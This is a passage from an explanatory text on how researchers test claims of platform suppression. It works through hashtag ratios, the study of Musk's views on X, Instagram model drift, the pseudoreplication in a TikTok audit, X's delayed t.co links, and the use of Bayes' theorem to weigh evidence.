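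The study had no date for a suspected change, so it could not separate suppression from lasting differences between the platforms. Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, noted that the analysts counted every post since each platform began. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had seven more years to accumulate posts about Tibet. Matzko cited peaks in American interest in Tibet in April 2008 and December 2016, but only the second supports his argument, because Instagram did not exist in 2008. TikTok's users were also younger and may never have cared much about Tibet.

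The difference in age between the platforms cannot be the whole explanation. The Forward's *Young Americans are turning against Israel* reports that hashtags such as #BringThemHome, which became popular only after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, were also far more common on Instagram. J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, offered another possible explanation in a comment under Schneier's *TikTok Editorial Analysis* (2024). He argued that people on the two platforms may simply post about different things, so nobody can infer a biased algorithm from such counts.

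Post counts measure the supply of videos, which can differ greatly from their reach. Northeastern Global News reports an analysis of TikTok by the researcher Laura Edelson, who found 170,430 pro-Palestinian posts with 236 million views and 8,843 pro-Israeli posts with 14 million views. The ratio of posts was about 19 to 1, but the average views per post were similar, at about 1,400 and 1,600. Someone who counted only posts would suspect heavy suppression of the pro-Israeli side, although its average post got slightly more views. Matsumoto, Coehlo and colleagues (2026) also separate the number of available videos from their views, using more than 3,800 hand-labelled TikTok videos.

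Suppression can still reduce the supply of posts, because a platform may delete them and creators may give up on a topic that gets no views. The hashtag ratios were therefore a reason to investigate further, but weak evidence of throttling. Nobody can repeat the comparison now because TikTok switched off the hashtag counts. In a later report, the Network Contagion Research Institute used newly created accounts instead.

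### The jump in Elon Musk's views

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) tested whether X began promoting Elon Musk's posts at about the time he endorsed Donald Trump for president, on 13 July 2024. Researchers could use the same design to look for a sudden cut in reach.

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of engagement figures from January to late October 2024. The researchers used CUSUM to find when Musk's engagement changed, and the change point coincided with his endorsement of Donald Trump. They then used difference-in-differences to compare Musk with other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. Musk's view counts rose by 138%, and the other accounts' by 57%.

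Comparing Musk with the other accounts removes a large part of his apparent boost. His views rose to 2.38 times their earlier level, while the others' rose to 1.57 times, so he got about 52% more views than he would have at their growth rate. Iyer reports the effect as an additional 6.4 million views, but that figure has the same weakness as the raw subtraction in the recipe example. Musk started about 4.43 million views ahead of the other accounts, so if everyone had grown by 57%, his lead would have widened by about 2.5 million views without any special treatment.

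Using the data to choose the date can also exaggerate the effect. CUSUM selects the date when Musk's figures changed most clearly, so the periods before and after it will tend to differ greatly, even if part of the difference is due to chance. Graham and Andrejevic could test for this by running the same search on each comparison account and counting how often it finds a jump of similar size.

A gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* notes that the report never mentions the attack. The comparison accounts should capture the general rise in political interest, but not the added interest in Musk, who had just become one of Trump's most prominent supporters. More people may have visited his profile or shared his posts, and an unchanged algorithm would then have recommended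 those posts more widely.

Likes are weak evidence of where the extra views came from. They rose by 186% for Musk and 130% for the others, so likes per view rose by roughly 20% for him and 46% for them. If his extra views had come mainly from enthusiastic supporters, his likes per view should have risen at least as much as theirs. The smaller rise could mean that the feed was pushing his posts to less interested people, but it could also mean that the news drew curious readers.

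Musk's posts about rockets and cars would make a better control. If the public had become more interested in his politics, his political posts should have gained much more than his posts about rockets. If X had raised the ranking of his whole account, both kinds of post should have gained.

Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. The Republican-leaning accounts gained more views after mid-July, but there was no partisan difference in retweets, and Iyer found this comparison less compelling than the evidence about Musk. Pixel Envy adds that the Democratic-leaning accounts all belonged to lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republican-leaning ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. The two groups could easily respond differently to an assassination attempt, which makes the parallel-trends assumption doubtful.

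Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts on X in 2023, which makes a second intervention more believable. But the 2024 figures alone are not enough to distinguish an intervention from the effect of the news. Graham and Andrejevic write that certainty is impossible without access to the company's systems.

### When a model's predictions get worse

Researchers can also train a model on old posts to predict how well new ones should do. If posts begin to fall short of the predictions, the platform may have started to hold them back. Shao's (2025) University of Chicago master's thesis, *Instagram Shadowbans*, applied this method to 163,179 posts by 312 accounts in 14 groups, including cooks, politicians, and pro-Palestine and Zionist accounts. Instagram does not display views for ordinary posts, so Shao used likes.

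Instagram announced in February 2024 that it would stop proactively recommending political content. For each group, Shao trained a neural network on posts from before the announcement, using their captions, their timing and the likes on the account's previous 14 posts. The trained model then predicted the likes on later posts. Shao compared two changes:

- *Data drift* is a change in the average number of likes, measured on a logarithmic scale.
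- *Model drift* is a change in the model's errors, for example if it begins to predict too many likes.

If a group's likes fall and the model predicts more than it received, the group may simply have become less popular. Shao therefore looked for cases where likes rose but the model predicted even more, which Shao takes as a sign that Instagram is holding the posts back.

Likes on both pro-Palestine and Zionist posts jumped after 7 October 2023 and were still above their earlier average after the February announcement. The model predicted too few likes for the Zionist accounts, as one would expect if it was trained mostly on posts from before the jump. But it predicted too many for the pro-Palestine accounts once its training data included at least a week of posts from after the attack. Shao concludes that Instagram may have begun to reduce pro-Palestine content as early as that week.

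Comparing the two groups is the best part of the design, because the same war raised interest in both. But the model could have produced this result without any suppression. During a surge, each post tends to get more likes than the last, so a model trained on those weeks may extrapolate that growth. When the surge ends, it will predict too many likes, even though the posts still get more than before the war. The two groups' surges may also have ended differently. Shao found that the pro-Palestine accounts, especially the most active ones, soon posted less often, while the Zionist accounts kept up their pace.

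The method can also miss real suppression. If Instagram permanently halved an account's reach, the account's recent likes would halve too, and the model's predictions would fall to match after a few dozen posts. The method is therefore better at detecting a change in treatment than a lasting penalty.

Shao ran a control on posts from 2023, before the policy announcement, and the model's errors still changed significantly for several groups. The model began to predict too many likes for cooking accounts. It also predicted too many for Democratic politicians even though their likes rose, a pattern that Shao later read as a sign of reduced reach. Instagram may already have been limiting politicians' posts in 2023, but the control makes it harder to treat this pattern as reliable evidence of a policy. In a later comparison, around January 2025, the pattern appeared for commercial brands, though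 neither announcement had mentioned them.

Shao acknowledges that the data contain only posts that Instagram had not removed, and that other events may have affected the results. In October 2023, these included the war itself, the bug that Meta reported in Stories, and Meta's lower threshold for hiding posts in parts of the Middle East. The Markup's experiment found no difference between the two sides, but it did not measure how many people saw each photo. Established accounts on both sides could test Shao's conclusion more directly by publishing similar posts at the same times and comparing the reach Instagram reports for each.

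## How false findings of suppression arise

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same view counts, depending on what they treat as one observation. Ibrahim and Girmay showed this in July 2026 with TikTok data they had collected that April.

Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 accounts that took a side on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or ICE. Their software recorded public view counts every hour, collecting 556,946 readings from 2,753 videos. They used votes from three language models to identify 940 videos about these topics. Like Galeazzi and colleagues, they divided each video's views by its author's follower count.

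Pooling the hourly readings made pro-Palestinian videos appear to have less reach than pro-Israeli ones, with a p-value below 10^−140. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance if there is no real difference. Calculating one figure per account instead gave a p-value of 0.81, so chance alone would usually produce a gap at least that large. For the Trump comparison, the p-value rose from a number too small for the software to store to 0.71. The account-level test showed no gap for ICE either, but with only 11 accounts and 21 videos, that result is weak evidence.

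### Counting one video 184 times

The two analyses differ in their *unit of analysis*, which is what researchers count as one independent observation. The pooled analysis counted each hourly reading, and the later one counted each account.

Counting repeated, related measurements as if they were independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) illustrates it with mice. To find out whether males have heavier brains than females, a researcher could weigh the brains of five males and five females once each, or those of one male and one female five times each. Both designs produce ten measurements, but the second covers only two mice, and one of them may have a heavier brain for reasons unrelated to sex.

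Hourly readings of a video are like repeated weighings of a mouse. If one of Mara's videos has 5,000 views at noon, it will have about 5,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost nothing. The *design effect* measures how much this repetition inflates the sample:

D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the average number of readings per video and r is the correlation between readings of the same video. If r is 0, two readings of one video are no more alike than readings of two different videos, and D is 1. If r is 1, all readings of a video are identical, and D equals m.

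The 940 videos on the three topics had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and the correlation was 0.98. The design effect is therefore 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing the number of readings by 180 gives an *effective sample size* of about 960, so the readings carry roughly as much information as one reading each from 960 unrelated videos.

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many readings per video. A correlation of only 0.02 would still produce a design effect of 4.7. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) give the same formula for economic data in *Cluster-Robust Inference* and warn that large groups of related observations can cause enormous errors.

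Copying every row of a spreadsheet 100 times adds no information, but it can make the p-value extremely small. The gap between the two sides stays the same, but the software counts each copy as a separate observation, so it reports a margin of error one tenth as large. A gap of one standard error, which chance would produce about 32% of the time, becomes a gap of ten standard errors, and the p-value falls from 0.32 to less than one in 10^22.

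### Videos from the same account

Even 960 is too high for this comparison, because videos by the same author are also related. They share followers, a style and a posting schedule. The Trump videos came from 31 accounts and the Israel–Palestine videos from 25.

The accounts also contributed very unequally. The median was five videos per account on a topic, but one account had 164. Only two of the six sides had that many videos in total, the anti-Trump side with 246 and the pro-Palestinian side with 305, so this account must have supplied more than half of its side's videos. If its followers had lost interest, its whole side could have looked suppressed.

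Ibrahim and Girmay expressed the size of each gap as *Cliff's delta*. To calculate it, they formed every possible pair of one account from each side. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of accounts on the two sides, then

δ = (pairs in which side 1 is ahead − pairs in which side 2 is ahead) / (n₁ × n₂).

Delta is 0 if the two sides are ahead equally often and 1 if the first side is always ahead. For Trump, it was 0.08 in favour of the pro-Trump accounts, so they were ahead in about 54% of the 238 pairs.

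With videos as the unit, the same comparison gave a delta of 0.40 and a p-value of 4 × 10^−10. Pseudoreplication cannot explain all of the difference from the account-level result, because copying rows lowers the p-value but does not change delta, which was 0.08 with accounts as the unit. Delta probably differs mainly because the video-level comparison gives more weight to accounts that post more, while the account-level comparison weights all accounts equally.

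For that vote, Ibrahim and Girmay took the highest reach recorded for each video, then the median across the account's videos. They tested the gap between the sides with a *permutation test*, which counts how often shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. Yan and Wu's shuffling of the comment data worked the same way.

Suppose three tenants' accounts all have lower reach than three landlords' accounts. There are 20 ways to choose three accounts out of six. One gives the tenants the three accounts with the lowest reach, and another gives them the three with the highest. If reach were unrelated to whether an account belonged to a tenant or a landlord, a gap this extreme in either direction would therefore have a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. Taking hourly readings for a year would not lower that figure, because there would still be only six accounts.

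Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the side labels 20,000 times. Gaps at least as large as the observed ones appeared in 75% of the shuffles for Trump and 91% for Israel and Palestine.

### Testing the test

Assigning the accounts to sides at random 3,000 times showed how often each method raises a false alarm, because random assignment removes any real connection between an account's side and its reach. A sound test at the usual 5% threshold should show a significant gap in about 5% of these trials. The account-level test showed one in about 4% of them, and the pooled test in 95%.

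A positive result from the pooled test is therefore almost worthless. Suppose auditors examine 200 topics, and a platform suppresses one side in 100 of them. Even if the pooled test catches all 100, it will also flag about 95 of the others, so a flagged topic has only a 51% chance of being a real case. If the account-level test catches 70 of the real cases and wrongly flags five other topics, a topic it flags has a 93% chance of being real.

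MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which tests that treated related groups as independent produced more false positives as the sample grew, if the number of truly independent groups stayed the same.

Researchers can keep every video in the analysis and still avoid most of this problem by using *clustered standard errors*. These allow for any correlation between videos from the same account and require only that different accounts be independent. Ibrahim and Girmay used them in a model that controlled for follower count and video age. Pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as comparable anti-Trump ones, with a p-value of 0.07.

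However, clustered standard errors are often too small when there are few clusters, and this model had only 37 for Trump. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap* as one remedy. It simulates many datasets in which the sides do not differ, by randomly reversing the sign of the unexplained part of the results, account by account. The p-value is the share of simulations with a result at least as strong as the real one. With this method, the p-value rose from 0.07 to 0.22.

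### Nine chances to find something

Even a sound test will produce false alarms if researchers run it often enough. Ibrahim and Girmay tested three outcomes on each topic: reach, engagement per view, and how fast videos gained views. If there is no suppression, nine independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95^9) of producing at least one significant result.

They used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third by a third, and so on. Two of the three engagement tests had low p-values, 0.007 for Israel and Palestine and 0.016 for Trump. These rose to 0.021 and 0.025 after correction for three tests and were still significant, but correction for all nine tests raised them to 0.064 and 0.073,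 which are not significant.

Both corrections are defensible, so researchers who choose between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the conclusion they prefer. *Pre-registration* prevents this by having them specify their outcomes, unit of analysis and tests before running the analysis. Ibrahim and Girmay had committed in advance to correcting each outcome separately. They also ran 24 defensible versions of the analysis, varying the unit, the outcome and the languages included. Nineteen gave significant results, but not all in the same direction. Every version that used hourly readings as the unit gave a significant result.

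Correcting for multiple tests would not have exposed the original error, because a p-value of 10^−140 multiplied by nine is still tiny. The correction adjusts for the number of tests the researchers ran, but the error was pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent.

### Audience size, video age and language

Even with the right unit, the two sides may differ in ways unrelated to how TikTok treats them. Such a difference is a *confounder* if it could itself produce the gap.

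Pro-Palestinian accounts in the sample had a median of 274,000 followers, 3.6 times the median for pro-Israeli accounts. Dividing views by followers corrects for this only if views rise in proportion to followers. On this topic, Ibrahim and Girmay found that larger accounts got hardly any more views than smaller ones. If two accounts get the same number of views but one has 3.6 times as many followers, that account's views per follower will be 72% lower. Galeazzi and colleagues' p-score for X would have the same bias if views there rose more slowly than follower counts.

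The videos' ages differed even more. The researchers first recorded the typical pro-Palestinian video less than an hour after its publication, and the typical pro-Israeli one after 128 hours, or about five days. Suppose two videos each get 500 views in their first hour and 10,000 in their first week. If the researchers start recording one in its first hour and the other on its sixth day, the first will have a much lower average view count, even though TikTok treated them identically.

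The third confounder was language. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israeli accounts almost never did, so a gap between the sides could also reflect a difference between Arabic-speaking and English-speaking audiences. Because language and side overlapped so closely, statistical controls could not fully separate their effects.

Ibrahim and Girmay therefore repeated the account-level test with English videos only. Delta changed from 0.06 to −0.21, now in favour of the pro-Palestinian side, but was still not significant. When they kept only videos first recorded within 24 hours of posting, delta was 0.13, also not significant. These checks make it less likely that language or age concealed a large gap, but they could easily miss a smaller one because they use fewer videos. The language check would also miss any demotion of political posts in Arabic, because it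 excludes those posts.

### Why high engagement does not exclude suppression

The clearest difference Ibrahim and Girmay found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than the accounts on the other side, with deltas of 0.51 and 0.64. Comments per view hardly differed.

An earlier study, *The Image War Moves to TikTok* (Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai, 2025), found a similar difference at the level of individual posts. It compared 126 posts tagged #gazaunderattack with 192 tagged #israelunderattack, all from the 12 days of fighting in May 2021. The pro-Palestinian posts got more likes, comments and shares, even after controls for follower count and for the persuasive strategies in each post.

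Ibrahim and Girmay criticise this study for treating posts as independent. The criticism is fair if some authors had several posts in the sample, but the error would be far smaller than in the pooled hourly data, because each post appeared only once. If each author had two posts with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect would be 1.5 instead of 180. Using the wrong unit makes the stated certainty unreliable, but the finding may still be correct, and here the account-level analysis gives a result in the same direction. Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai did not claim that TikTok had suppressed anyone. They counted total reactions, which depend on both how many people see a post and how they respond.

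Ibrahim and Girmay think that equal reach with higher engagement suggests a keen audience more than suppression. They acknowledge that engagement alone cannot show which explanation is right, and suppression can even raise the engagement rate. Suppose one of Mara's videos normally gets 3,000 views from followers, 10% of whom like it, and 7,000 from strangers, 1% of whom like it. It gets 370 likes from 10,000 views, a rate of 3.7%. If the platform stops recommending her videos to strangers, she keeps 3,000 views and 300 likes, and her rate rises to 10%.

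Equal reach could also hide a penalty. If TikTok's system favours videos that people like and share, the side with more likes and shares per view should get more reach, and a penalty could cancel out that advantage. Northeastern Global News reports that Edelson also found 12.6 likes per hundred views on pro-Palestinian videos, against 8.5 on pro-Israeli ones. She argues that TikTok favours videos with very broad appeal, which limits how far minority views can spread. A video that a small group loves could then get many likes per view without spreading far, even without a penalty.

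### What the null result leaves open

Ibrahim and Girmay overstate their result when they conclude that their data rule out moderate to large suppression on the two topics with enough accounts. The 95% confidence interval for the reach gap, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.34 to 0.49 for Trump and from −0.41 to 0.51 for Israel and Palestine. *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure* (Meissel and Yao, 2024) lists the conventional thresholds as 0.15 for a small effect, 0.33 for a medium one and 0.47 for a large one. Both intervals therefore include medium effects and some large ones. At a delta of 0.49, the pro-Trump account would have more reach in about three out of four pairs.

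The study's *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, supports the same reading. In the researchers' own simulations, the test had a 63% to 70% chance of detecting a delta of 0.5, so it would miss an effect that large about one time in three. The study detected the engagement gap, which shows that the design can detect effects of this size but not that it does so reliably.

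The model with clustered errors is even less conclusive. Based on its interval for Trump, anti-Trump videos could be getting anywhere from a sixth as many views as comparable pro-Trump videos to about 10% more. A halving of reach, like Mara's, is well within that range. The researchers also found no gap in either half of April, but they tracked largely the same accounts in both halves, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

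Some forms of suppression would escape this design however many accounts it included:

- **Demotion of single posts.** Suppose an account's five videos would have got 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 views. If TikTok hides the last two, the median falls only to 8,000. If it hides the first two, the median does not change at all.
- **Demotion of a whole topic.** If TikTok halved the reach of every video about Trump, both sides would lose equally and no gap would appear. Researchers would need a negative control to detect this.
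- **Demotion offset by the audience.** As with the videos about ICE in January 2026, extra interest from viewers could conceal a cut in reach.

The study is strong evidence that the pooled result was false. It is also useful evidence against a very large penalty on one side's accounts, but weak evidence against a moderate penalty.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Ibrahim and Girmay propose that future audits first decide what the independent unit is, then report the design effect and effective sample size before any pooled test. If researchers suspect that single posts are being demoted, they can analyse posts, but with a method that accounts for posts by the same author. They should make the groups comparable in account size, video age, language and region before attributing a gap to politics. They should register the analysis in advance and publish the results of all reasonable versions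 of it. They should report the test's power and how large an effect the data can exclude, and leave claims about causes to randomised experiments on the platform.

The protocol cannot rescue a study that has too few accounts. Lazic and colleagues warn that a correct reanalysis of pseudoreplicated data may have so little power that the experiment is of hardly any use. Auditors therefore need to work out the number of accounts before they start. *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* gives an approximate formula for the type of rank test that Ibrahim and Girmay used. For two groups of equal size, a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power, it simplifies to

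N ≈ 10.5 / δ²,

where N is the total number of accounts.

| Cliff's delta | Conventional size | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Large | about 42 |
| 0.33 | Medium | about 96 |
| 0.15 | Small | about 465 |

Auditors can convert a loss of reach into Cliff's delta if they know how much accounts normally vary. Suppose the median account gets 1,000 views per 1,000 followers, and about two thirds of accounts get between 220 and 4,500. If the logarithms of these rates follow a bell curve, halving the reach of every account on one side produces a delta of about 0.26. Auditors would need around 160 accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the 31 accounts in the Trump comparison, the chance would be about 23%.

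These numbers assume a single test and two groups that are otherwise alike, so an audit of several topics would need more accounts. The formula can also be inaccurate. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test*, point out that a well-known approximation of this kind assumes the same variability with and without an effect, and may give a study too few participants or too many. To plan an epilepsy trial, they instead took the seizure counts of 28 earlier patients, halved each count to represent a drug that works, and calculated the required sample from the two sets of numbers. Auditors could do the same with the view counts of accounts they have no reason to think a platform suppressed, halving each count to represent the penalty they want to detect.

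## Telling targeting from faults and general rules

A sound test with enough accounts can show that a platform treats some accounts or links worse than others, but finding out why takes further evidence. X's treatment of outside links in 2023 is a useful case because the difference was too large and regular to be chance, so investigators could focus on the cause.

### The delayed links on X

X replaces each link that users post with a short address on its own domain, t.co, and its server redirects readers from there to the site. Early on 15 August 2023, a user of the technology forum Hacker News reported that some of these redirects were slow. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s X* (2023) describes tests that reporters ran the same day. Links to the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack, all of which Musk had publicly attacked or ridiculed, took about five seconds.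 Links to most other sites, including Fox News, YouTube and the Post itself, took a second or less.

Hours after the story appeared, X began to remove the delays. It confirmed the removal to Reuters but did not explain it, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *X apparently added 5-second delay for links to sites Musk doesn’t like* (2023). But nearly a month later, The Markup found that links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack still took an average of 2,544 milliseconds to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for links to 59 other domains.

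The Markup's reporters started with 20 domains that X had slowed or blocked, or that Musk had criticised. They drew a control group at random from 1,924 domains of news sites, companies, nonprofits and other popular sites. For each domain, they took a random sample of links from tweets and timed how long t.co needed to redirect each one. They repeated the requests every hour for four days, from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. As a negative control, they also tested the same links with Bitly, another company's link shortener.

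| Result | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Links to 59 other domains redirected in 39 milliseconds on average | t.co was slow for every site |
| Bitly redirected to the same four sites in under 50 milliseconds | The four sites were slow to respond |
| The delay was consistent at every hour for four days | A brief overload or a busy time of day |
| The delay was consistent in all three cities | A fault in a local network |
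| The links came from a random sample of tweets | Something about a particular author or post |

The remaining explanation is that X's own servers treated links differently depending on where they led. That could still have been a general rule, such as an extra security check on sites where anyone can publish, since scammers use them. All four delayed sites fit that description, but so do YouTube and Mastodon, and the Post had found no delay for either.

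The result also depended on the software that requested the links. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, noted that the delay did not occur when people used curl, a common program for requesting web pages, with its default settings, because t.co handled curl's requests differently. An auditor who relied on curl with those settings would have missed the delay.

Gruber thought on the first day that a bug and deliberate spite were equally likely. The Markup's later results make a bug less likely, because by then X knew about the delay and had removed it for the news sites but not for four competitors.

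### How readers found more delayed sites

The Markup published a tool that let readers time any t.co link, along with a bot that alerted the newsroom when a link seemed slow. The Markup's *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links, Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* reports that readers soon found delays on three more services: the crowdfunding site Patreon and the Meta-owned messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger.

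Readers test the links they already suspect, so the reporters ran their own check. They created new links to the 25 top-earning Patreon campaigns and timed them over several days. They also tested 25 randomly selected, recently tweeted links to each of the messaging services. All showed the same delay of about 2.5 seconds except six Messenger links, and the reporters could not explain those exceptions.

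Every new t.co link to Patreon had a delay, while dozens of older ones had none. This is strong evidence that Patreon's servers did not cause the delay, since old and new links led to the same site. A test using only old links would have missed the delay.

Commercial rivalry fits the longer list better than Musk's personal dislikes do, because all the services that The Markup found X delaying competed at least partly with features that X offered or planned, such as messaging and payments to creators. Musk's dislikes had never fully explained the pattern, since Poynter observed in August that links to NPR, which he had also criticised, seemed unaffected. However, YouTube was also a rival and had escaped the delay in August. Under either motive, a rule that slows links because of where they lead is targeted suppression.

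### Why lost reach is harder to explain

The same summer, the New York Times also seemed to lose reach on X. *Twitter appears to throttle New York Times* (Tani, 2023) used data from the analytics company NewsWhip on 300,000 influential X users. Engagement with posts linking to the Times dropped sharply from late July or early August. Engagement with links to CNN, the BBC and the Washington Post did not drop similarly, and on Facebook, engagement with Times links held steady relative to other outlets.

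Tani's comparisons resemble The Markup's, with other news outlets in place of the control domains and Facebook in place of Bitly. They make it unlikely that people lost interest in news generally, or that the Times's journalism declined in a way that put off readers everywhere. But they cannot rule out a change among X's users. Musk had told people on X to cancel their Times subscriptions, and if his supporters stopped sharing its articles, engagement would fall only for the Times and only on X. The delay itself may also have stopped some people from reading and sharing the articles. Tani found explanations other than suppression hard to believe, but these two are plausible enough to leave the cause open.

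The delay was easier to investigate because users' opinions cannot change how long a server takes to redirect a link. The same server redirected other links in 39 milliseconds, which gave an obvious baseline, and the delayed links took about 65 times as long. Anyone could repeat that measurement within minutes, but nobody can measure what the Times's audience in August would have been without the suspected penalty.

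People affected by the delay could not easily diagnose it from engagement either. A member of the band Eve 6 told The Markup that its Patreon links had been getting "remarkably little reaction" compared with its other posts. The band was right that X was slowing the links, but the delay began only after a click, so it could not directly explain why fewer people reacted to the posts. Posts with links already tended to get fewer views on X.

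### What a fault or a general rule can imitate

The delayed links had several features that people take as signs of targeting, but each can have another cause.

One sign of targeting is specificity, meaning that the harm falls on the suspected targets and spares similar cases. In July 2024, Facebook blocked scores of posts by In-Depth Solomons, an investigative newsroom in Solomon Islands, but only a few from outlets in neighbouring countries. Meta blamed a technical error, but OCCRP (2024), a network of investigative journalists to which the newsroom belongs, quotes an expert who thought that users had probably reported the site as spam. In that case, the users who filed the reports may well have singled out the newsroom, but Facebook would have applied a general rule about reported sites.

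A problem that persists over time and across countries is not temporary or local, but it could still come from a wrong setting, which can last for months and affect every country. A general rule can also produce a regular pattern that looks deliberate. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered an allegation that Gmail had sent the committee's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found that Gmail marked a larger share of campaign emails as spam in weeks when the campaigns sent more of them. If the committee sent most of its emails at the same time each month, a general rule about volume could produce the monthly pattern.

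A fault can also leave the negative control unaffected. Suppose Mara's videos about rent lose reach while a colleague's recipe videos do not. If an update broke the software that reads captions, and only the rent videos relied on captions to reach viewers, the difference would look like suppression of a topic. A better control would be videos on another topic that also rely on captions to reach viewers.

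Changing only the suspected trigger usually gives stronger evidence. In April 2024, Meta blocked all links to the Kansas Reflector, a nonprofit newspaper, as a cybersecurity threat. About seven hours later it restored most of them, but not the link to a column criticising Facebook. Morrow reports in *Meta is accused of censoring a non-profit newspaper and an independent journalist* that Marisa Kabas, a journalist in New York, then republished the column on her own website as an experiment and shared it on Threads. Within minutes Meta removed her post, and for about two hours it blocked every link to her site. The newspaper's editors also tried linking to a copy of the column outside their own site, according to The Pitch's *‘Facebook has nuked our page’*.

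Kabas had changed the website and kept the text, so her result suggested that the text was causing the blocks. Meta called the blocking a security error, though many people would have inferred that it was censoring criticism. Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate* quotes the newspaper's later conclusion that Facebook's automated system had misclassified the article as a security risk and then blocked the sites that published it. An internal review by the newspaper's parent organisation agreed. Neither the newspaper nor its parent had Meta's records, but both had reason to be suspicious of the company, so their conclusion deserves some weight.

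The experiment could not separate the column's criticism from its other features, such as its structure, its links or an unlucky combination of words. Kabas could have separated them by publishing two more versions on separate, otherwise similar sites. One would have kept the layout and links but praised Facebook, and the other would have made the same criticism with different wording and layout. If Meta had blocked the praise and allowed the reworded criticism, the criticism could not have been the trigger.

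People also infer targeting from when a problem begins and ends. The Hacker News user told the Post that he first saw delays on Times links on 4 August, the day Musk attacked the newspaper over its coverage of South Africa. This is one person's recollection, and the delays may have started before he noticed them. FlowingData (2025) describes a New York Times analysis of three X users whose views fell after disputes with Musk. The timing suggests targeting, but a public quarrel can also lead Musk's followers to mute someone. To know how unusual such falls are, researchers would have to include disputes after which nobody lost views. A fault can also begin at a suspicious moment, as the TikTok outage did three days after the app's change of ownership.

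A problem that ends after publicity is similarly ambiguous, because a company would be as eager to fix an embarrassing fault as to drop an embarrassing penalty. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* reports the committee's statement that the mass diversion of its emails stopped in October 2022, the month the committee sued. Google might have ended a penalty or corrected an error, or the committee might have changed how it sent its emails. X's partial reversal was more informative, since repairing a single accidental fault would probably have restored the rivals' links along with the news links.

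Replication by others makes a measurement error less likely. According to the Goldstein Report's *Elon Musk’s X is throttling traffic to websites he dislikes*, Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, reproduced the delay, and the New York Times measured it at about 4.5 seconds. But replication doesn't distinguish a penalty from a fault, because a fault is just as repeatable. Anyone who shared the Kansas Reflector's column that Friday could have confirmed the block without learning its cause.

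### Combining several weak signs

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of an explanation after taking into account both the evidence and how common the explanation was to begin with. If R means that an account is restricted and E is the evidence, then

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)].

Suppose 2.34% of accounts are restricted, the rate that Le Merrer and colleagues found around random Twitter accounts in 2020. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 90% of restricted accounts and 20% of other accounts see a sharp drop in reach during a given month. Mara's reach has dropped sharply. The probability that her account is restricted is

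(0.90 × 0.0234) / (0.90 × 0.0234 + 0.20 × 0.9766) = 0.097, or about 10%.

As with the classifier for banned profiles, unrestricted accounts produce most of the alarms because they far outnumber restricted ones. Among 10,000 accounts, about 211 of the 234 restricted accounts and about 1,953 of the 9,766 unrestricted ones have a drop.

Suppose a stranger searches for Mara's exact handle and cannot find her. Assume this happens to 60% of restricted accounts and, because of failed requests and similar problems, to 1% of unrestricted ones. Among accounts with a drop, about 126 of the 211 restricted accounts would be missing from search, but only about 20 of the 1,953 unrestricted ones. The probability that Mara's account is restricted therefore rises to about 87%.

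The second sign is much stronger evidence than a drop in reach because it is 60 times as common among restricted accounts as among others, whereas a drop is only 4.5 times as common. Fewer restricted accounts show the second sign than show a drop, but a sign can miss some cases and still be good evidence if it is rare among unrestricted accounts.

The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent within each group. A fault in the search index could break this assumption by both hiding accounts from search and lowering their reach. If 10% of the unrestricted accounts with a drop were missing from search instead of 1%, there would be about 195 such accounts instead of 20, and the probability would be only 39%.

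The 87% probability applies only to the claim that Mara's account is restricted. Suppose one restriction in ten is a response to an author's views and the rest come from spam rules. If both kinds produce the same two signs, the probability that the platform restricted Mara for her views is about 9%. More evidence of low reach would barely raise that figure. She would need a result that is much more likely if the platform is targeting her views than if it is applying a spam rule. For example, her petition posts might disappear while equally repetitive posts about a bake sale stay visible.

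### Effect, rule and intent

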